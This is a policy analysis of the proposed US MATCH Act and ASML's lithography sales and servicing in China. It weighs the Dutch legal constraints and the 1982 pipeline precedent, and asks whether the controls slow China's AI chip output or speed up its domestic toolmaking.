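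The Dutch government already requires licences for most of the immersion machines at issue, so much of the dispute is about how freely it can grant them. To satisfy the MATCH Act, it would have to start from a presumption of refusal instead of judging each sale on its merits. American officials would monitor its licensing decisions and judge whether it was refusing enough applications. If they found that an ally had "materially weakened" its controls, including through the way it handled licences, they would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days.

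The 2023 BIS rule on the NXT:1970i and 1980i was a milder form of this pressure, because the Dutch could still approve sales once they had added the machines to their own control list. The MATCH Act would remove most of that freedom.

Dutch law may also make it difficult to match the American controls. Dutch export orders are based on public security and name no country, so they fit poorly with a presumption against selling to one country, even to its factories that make ordinary chips. Dutch officials might meet the "practical effect" test by keeping their country-neutral rules and refusing nearly all Chinese applications, but they would still need a security reason for each refusal.

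### The case for forcing the issue

Supporters of the bill argue that American toolmakers should not lose sales because of export controls that competitors in allied countries do not face. Baumgartner's texts list a "level global playing field" among their aims and forbid any use of the waiver that would harm the technological leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. The argument is stronger for deposition and etching equipment, which Japan's Tokyo Electron sells in direct competition with American companies, than for lithography. No American company sells lithography machines like ASML's, so ASML's sales of them to China do not take orders from American rivals.

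Supporters also argue that years of persuasion have failed, as does the Just Security article. The record is more mixed. Persuasion kept EUV machines out of China and produced the Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023. But it was slow, Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime, and ASML remained largely free to service machines already in China. Supporters can fairly argue that voluntary alignment leaves gaps for years, but allies have not refused to act.

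The Just Security article proposes a new allied regime modelled on CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It presents the STRIDE Act, a separate US bill, as the incentive to join and the MATCH Act as the threat. The article bases its case on ordinary chips as well as AI computing power. Including ordinary chips makes agreement with the Dutch harder, because their case-by-case licensing is meant to allow for sales to factories that make them.

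CoCom members needed unanimous consent to export embargoed goods, so each could block another's sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, gives members no such veto, so a new CoCom would leave the Netherlands with less control over its own exports than it has now under Wassenaar. But the Netherlands would have chosen to join, and it would gain a say over American exports in return. Under the MATCH Act, US officials would consult allies during the review but make the final decisions themselves.

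### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States claimed similar authority over European exports in 1982, during a dispute about a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. The allies had a standing committee on export controls, CoCom, but it did not embargo this equipment and so did not prevent the dispute.

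European governments resisted. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Washington then cut several of those companies off from American oil and gas technology. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver seismic sensors that a French buyer wanted for the Soviet Union. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them, finding that international law gave the United States no basis for applying its ban to a Dutch company in that case. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November, and the allies agreed to work on tighter common rules for trade with the Soviet bloc.

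The 1982 pipeline dispute supports the Dutch legal argument and shows that allies can make Washington retreat. But Reagan could lift his restrictions by executive decision, whereas the MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to impose the controls and allow it to lift them only after the ally had adopted equivalent ones. The European governments of 1982 also wanted the pipeline built. The Dutch government shares some of Washington's fears about advanced chips in China, so it seems very unlikely to order ASML to ship a machine against American wishes.

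Such an order might not help ASML much. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. In 2018 the EU extended it to cover renewed US sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the American market and financial system. ASML would face a similar risk, since it needs both American components and American customers.

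### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

China could put ASML under the opposite legal pressure. A 2021 Chinese law forbids organisations to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue for damages. In April 2026 China added regulations against foreign claims of jurisdiction. If Washington refused ASML a licence to service a machine in China, the company could break American law by repairing it or be sued in China for declining to. In October IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, described ASML as at risk of being caught between the two governments.

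The severity of the conflict would depend on how Beijing enforced its rules and which government had imposed the restriction. An American order to a Dutch company is a more obvious target for rules against foreign jurisdiction than a Dutch export licence requirement, because states ordinarily control exports from their own territory. Beijing could still retaliate against a Dutch rule if it considered the rule discriminatory. But ASML would have a stronger legal defence if the Dutch government had blocked the sale, so the company has a practical reason to care who controls Dutch exports, even if the same machines stay out of China either way.

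## Do the controls slow China's AI chips or speed up its toolmaking?

Supporters of the controls expect China to make fewer and weaker AI chips without ASML's machines, while ASML's managers expect China to build its own machines. Both could turn out to be right, because the supporters are mainly talking about the next few years and ASML's managers about the next decade or two.

### The case for controlling machines

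The case for controls rests on compute governance, which means influencing AI development by controlling access to the chips it runs on. Training more capable models generally takes more computing power, as does serving more users. Computing power on that scale requires advanced chips, and a country that cannot buy enough of them has to make them. China cannot yet make the lithography machines needed to produce these chips, so withholding the machines limits the number and quality of AI chips it can make. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies this argument to the MATCH Act.

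Washington also restricts sales of finished AI chips, but CNAS argues that restricting chipmaking machines gives longer-lasting leverage. Smuggled chips fail or become obsolete within a few years, while a lithography machine keeps making new ones. The immersion model that China buys most can in theory perform 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that favours tighter controls. At 50 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 48,000 wafers, each carrying dozens or hundreds of chips. Lithography machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips.

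The argument weakens if China can buy the chips. IO+ notes that Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said its Chinese market share has dropped to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. The CNAS analysts concede that allied toolmakers will resent giving up Chinese revenue while American chip firms can still earn it, and they want Washington to tighten its chip controls too.

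### ASML's warning and its interest

ASML's managers have argued for years that a customer they cannot supply will become a competitor. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2023 that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them, though this would take time. Finance chief Roger Dassen told journalists in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report cited in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In May, the newspaper had reported a similar warning from Christophe Fouquet, chief executive since 2024.

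Dassen also complained that the bill would restrict eleven-year-old technology while China was importing many 3- and 4-nanometre chips, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). He thought the bill might lead Chinese firms to copy Western technology illegally even faster. His point about imports is fair, but the age of the machines matters less, because the NXT:1980Di, which dates from 2015, can make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning.

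Quell reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, a smaller share than in 2025. Estimates of the sales the bill puts at risk depend on what they include. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026) estimate that the affected lithography tools make up 10 to 15 percent of ASML's sales and that China accounts for about half of that, which implies a loss of 5 to 7.5 percent of ASML's sales. Servicing in China brings in a further $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk.

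Demand from elsewhere would offset some of the loss. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of AI. A capable Chinese competitor would be a more lasting problem, so ASML has good reason to worry about one, though it also has a commercial interest in exaggerating the threat.

### Chinese AI chips without EUV

China already makes advanced chips on immersion machines. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. A teardown reported in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that by late 2025 SMIC was making Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on a denser version of that process. Supporters of tighter rules blame gaps in the controls. Ball (2025) argued in testimony to a House committee that those gaps had "meaningfully enabled" China's progress.

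Making the chips this way is expensive and slow. AEI puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, with a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent. A consultant quoted in Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* estimates yields of 25 to 46 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometre class and 15 to 36 percent for its 5-nanometre class, across three Huawei chips. JP Morgan analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimate that Huawei's Ascend AI processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

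The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

That is a very large lead, but Huawei may be more limited at the moment by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI identifies as a tighter constraint than lithography. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it, and Huawei has relied on foreign stock and smuggling. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

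A rough calculation supports this view. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of its new Ascend 950 chips in 2026, each containing two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 400 square millimetres. The other 430,000 or so units are an older model that uses up stockpiled memory. About 140 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. If only a quarter of them work, the low end of the estimates for SMIC's 7-nanometre class, Huawei needs:

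2 × 1,070,000 / (140 × 0.25) ≈ 61,000 wafers

In September 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At that rate, a year's supply of the new Ascend chips would take about one month of SMIC's capacity. SMIC has other customers, and packaging will spoil some dies, but its capacity would still be well above what the Ascend chips need.

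KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which draws on Nikkei Asia's reporting, instead treats China's shortage of advanced production capacity as a key bottleneck. Both accounts may be right if Huawei gets priority at SMIC and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX have to wait.

Lithography should matter more as Chinese memory output grows. Epoch expects the weakness of Huawei's individual chips to become a larger constraint by 2028. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest generation. The lack of EUV accounts for much of that difference. More immersion machines would let China make more of its weaker chips but would not close the density gap. The MATCH Act would also affect the memory shortage by restricting equipment sales to CXMT,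 the largest Chinese memory maker and a growing producer of HBM.

### Chinese lithography machines

In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older of China's two main lithography firms, claimed that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for printing circuits on wafers came from Chinese suppliers. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that the machines were moving into volume production. The share of Chinese parts does not indicate how well a machine prints. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that SMEE built a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 that never sold commercially.

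More significantly, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a little-known state-owned company, had begun producing immersion DUV machines by July, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It had already delivered the first five, and trials in chip factories were starting, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

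Reuters' unnamed source thought the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a factory needs accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a handful of machines cannot demonstrate. The planned number of machines is also small compared with the nearly 90 immersion machines that AEI estimates Chinese firms bought from ASML in 2024.

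Chinese EUV is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, which contains parts from older ASML machines. It can produce some EUV light but no working chips. The precision optics remain very difficult to copy, according to Business Standard. Reuters reported that the official target was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. Commercial production could take much longer. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration tools in 2006, but TSMC did not begin making 5-nanometre chips with EUV until 2020.

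Forecasts for the two technologies differ accordingly. The UBS figures below come from The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, and the other two rows come from the AI Futures Project.

| Basis of the forecast | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS analysts' judgement | High-volume manufacturing in two to five years | No viable alternative within a decade |
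| How long ASML took from a comparable machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| How long the world industry took from its first efforts | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |

The AI Futures Project compared a Chinese immersion prototype of 2025 with ASML's systems of 2007. ASML had a machine capable of 7-nanometre work eight years later, and TSMC was using such machines commercially after eleven. At the same pace, China would have a capable machine in 2033 and be using such machines commercially in 2036. UBS's estimate is much earlier, partly because it covers volume production of immersion machines, whether or not they can make 7-nanometre chips. Machines that reliably printed 28-nanometre chips could meet UBS's forecast and still leave SMIC dependent on ASML's machines to make AI processors.

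ASML's history alone is a weak basis for forecasting China's progress. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, can recruit its former staff and can take its machines apart. They also have AI tools that ASML lacked in the 2010s. But Chinese suppliers are far less experienced than the German optics and laser firms that supply ASML.

China has gone much further with other chipmaking tools than with lithography. Its etching and deposition equipment is at or near the level that advanced chips require, though it may be slower and harder to supply in quantity, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers are taking revenue from Western and Japanese rivals in the market for older processes but pose little threat to ASML. In 2024 ASML had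 98.7 percent of the world market for immersion lithography machines. Withholding lithography machines should therefore limit Chinese chip production more than withholding etching or deposition tools, which Chinese firms can more easily replace.

### What Beijing had planned before 2019

The Chinese government wanted domestic lithography machines long before the US tried to keep ASML's out of China. SMEE was part of a state technology programme from its founding in 2002, and the government began another lithography project in 2008. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the national industrial plan, called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020. SMEE's failure to sell its 90-nanometre machine suggests that the effort fell far short.

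The controls seem to have changed Chinese chipmakers' behaviour more than they changed Beijing's aims. Chipmakers had little reason to use a worse machine while ASML's were freely available. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory. Two years later SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. Aishengna, which has since absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, was founded in August 2023, a few weeks before the Dutch licence requirement took effect.

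The timing does not prove that the controls were responsible, but a link is plausible because toolmakers improve their machines by running them in working factories, and the controls gave chipmakers a reason to let them do so. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive. CNAS accepts that they intensified Beijing's efforts.

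Supporters of the controls reply that selling machines also helps China replace them, because Chinese engineers learn from installing and servicing foreign tools. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. Tom's Hardware reports that American lawmakers have made the same argument about spare parts, which Chinese firms can copy.

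The controls probably both slow China's AI chips and speed up its toolmaking. SMEE's history suggests that Chinese toolmakers lacked willing customers as well as knowledge. Chinese firms could buy and study ASML's DUV machines for most of two decades, yet none built a competitive one. This supports ASML's view that cutting off sales speeds up Chinese toolmaking, but it doesn't show by how much. Most of the forecasts still put a Chinese machine capable of making AI chips in the 2030s.

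### What would happen if ASML stopped servicing

A ban on servicing would test both predictions sooner than a ban on sales, because it would affect machines China already has. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+, and Tom's Hardware reports that China currently makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines already installed there.

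These machines need a lot of maintenance. AEI describes specialised servicing about every six months, and ChinaTalk describes engineers stationed full-time in the factories to calibrate machines and swap parts. The laser that supplies the light also wears out and has to be replaced.

Without calibration, a machine's alignment would gradually drift, affecting advanced chips first. For example, an overlay error of 4 nanometres would be 36 percent of the width of an 11-nanometre line but only 9 percent of the width of a 43-nanometre line. An uncalibrated machine might therefore keep making ordinary chips long after it had become useless for AI processors.

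ChinaTalk reports that some experts believe all the affected tools would stop working within a year, but it is sceptical. ASML recruits its field engineers for China locally, and chipmakers could hire them at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply the lasers, and it is unclear whether they could still deliver them. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply substitutes, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. Chipmakers could also strip some machines to repair others.

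American toolmakers have needed a licence to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, yet SMIC had moved to a denser process by 2025. A general shutdown within a year therefore looks unlikely. The precedent is only partial, because SMIC could turn to Japanese or Chinese suppliers for many kinds of American tool but has no comparable alternative in lithography. If ASML's machines did stop, advanced chipmaking in China could end for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

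A gradual decline seems more likely than either a sudden stop or no effect. If the ban disabled an illustrative 10 percent of 300 machines each year, China would lose 30 a year. That is more than the 20 that Aishengna plans to build in 2027, and the replacements would be worse than the machines lost. AI chips might be unaffected for a while, however. If the Ascend 950 needs only about a month of SMIC's capacity, SMIC could keep its best machines for AI processors and cut production of other chips.

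The ban could also encourage copying. A chipmaker loses a lot of production if it dismantles a working ASML machine to study it, but much less if the machine is already broken and ASML cannot repair it.

### What evidence would favour each side

The AI Futures Project recommends watching whether chipmakers use domestic machines to produce real wafers, and paying little attention to one-off announcements. Repeat orders from SMIC for its advanced production lines would be strong evidence for ASML's view. If SMIC tested Aishengna's machines and then used them only for ordinary chips, supporters of the controls could reasonably say that China still depended on ASML for advanced chips.

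The best evidence on whether the controls slow China's AI chips will come once China has enough memory for them. If Huawei's output then stays at a few percent of Nvidia's, poor lithography will be a likely cause. If it rises quickly, that will show that the immersion machines already in China are enough to make AI chips at scale, and that controls on new sales came too late to prevent it.

Under either result, the controls could still slow China's AI chip production in the short term and reduce its dependence on foreign tools in the long term. Suppose a servicing ban sharply cut China's AI chip output for five years but also brought forward a capable Chinese immersion machine from 2035 to 2031. The United States would have a larger lead in computing power before 2031 and less leverage afterwards, although China would probably still lack EUV. Whether this would be a good trade depends on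 how much an AI lead matters in those years, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on all the figures for machines and chips.
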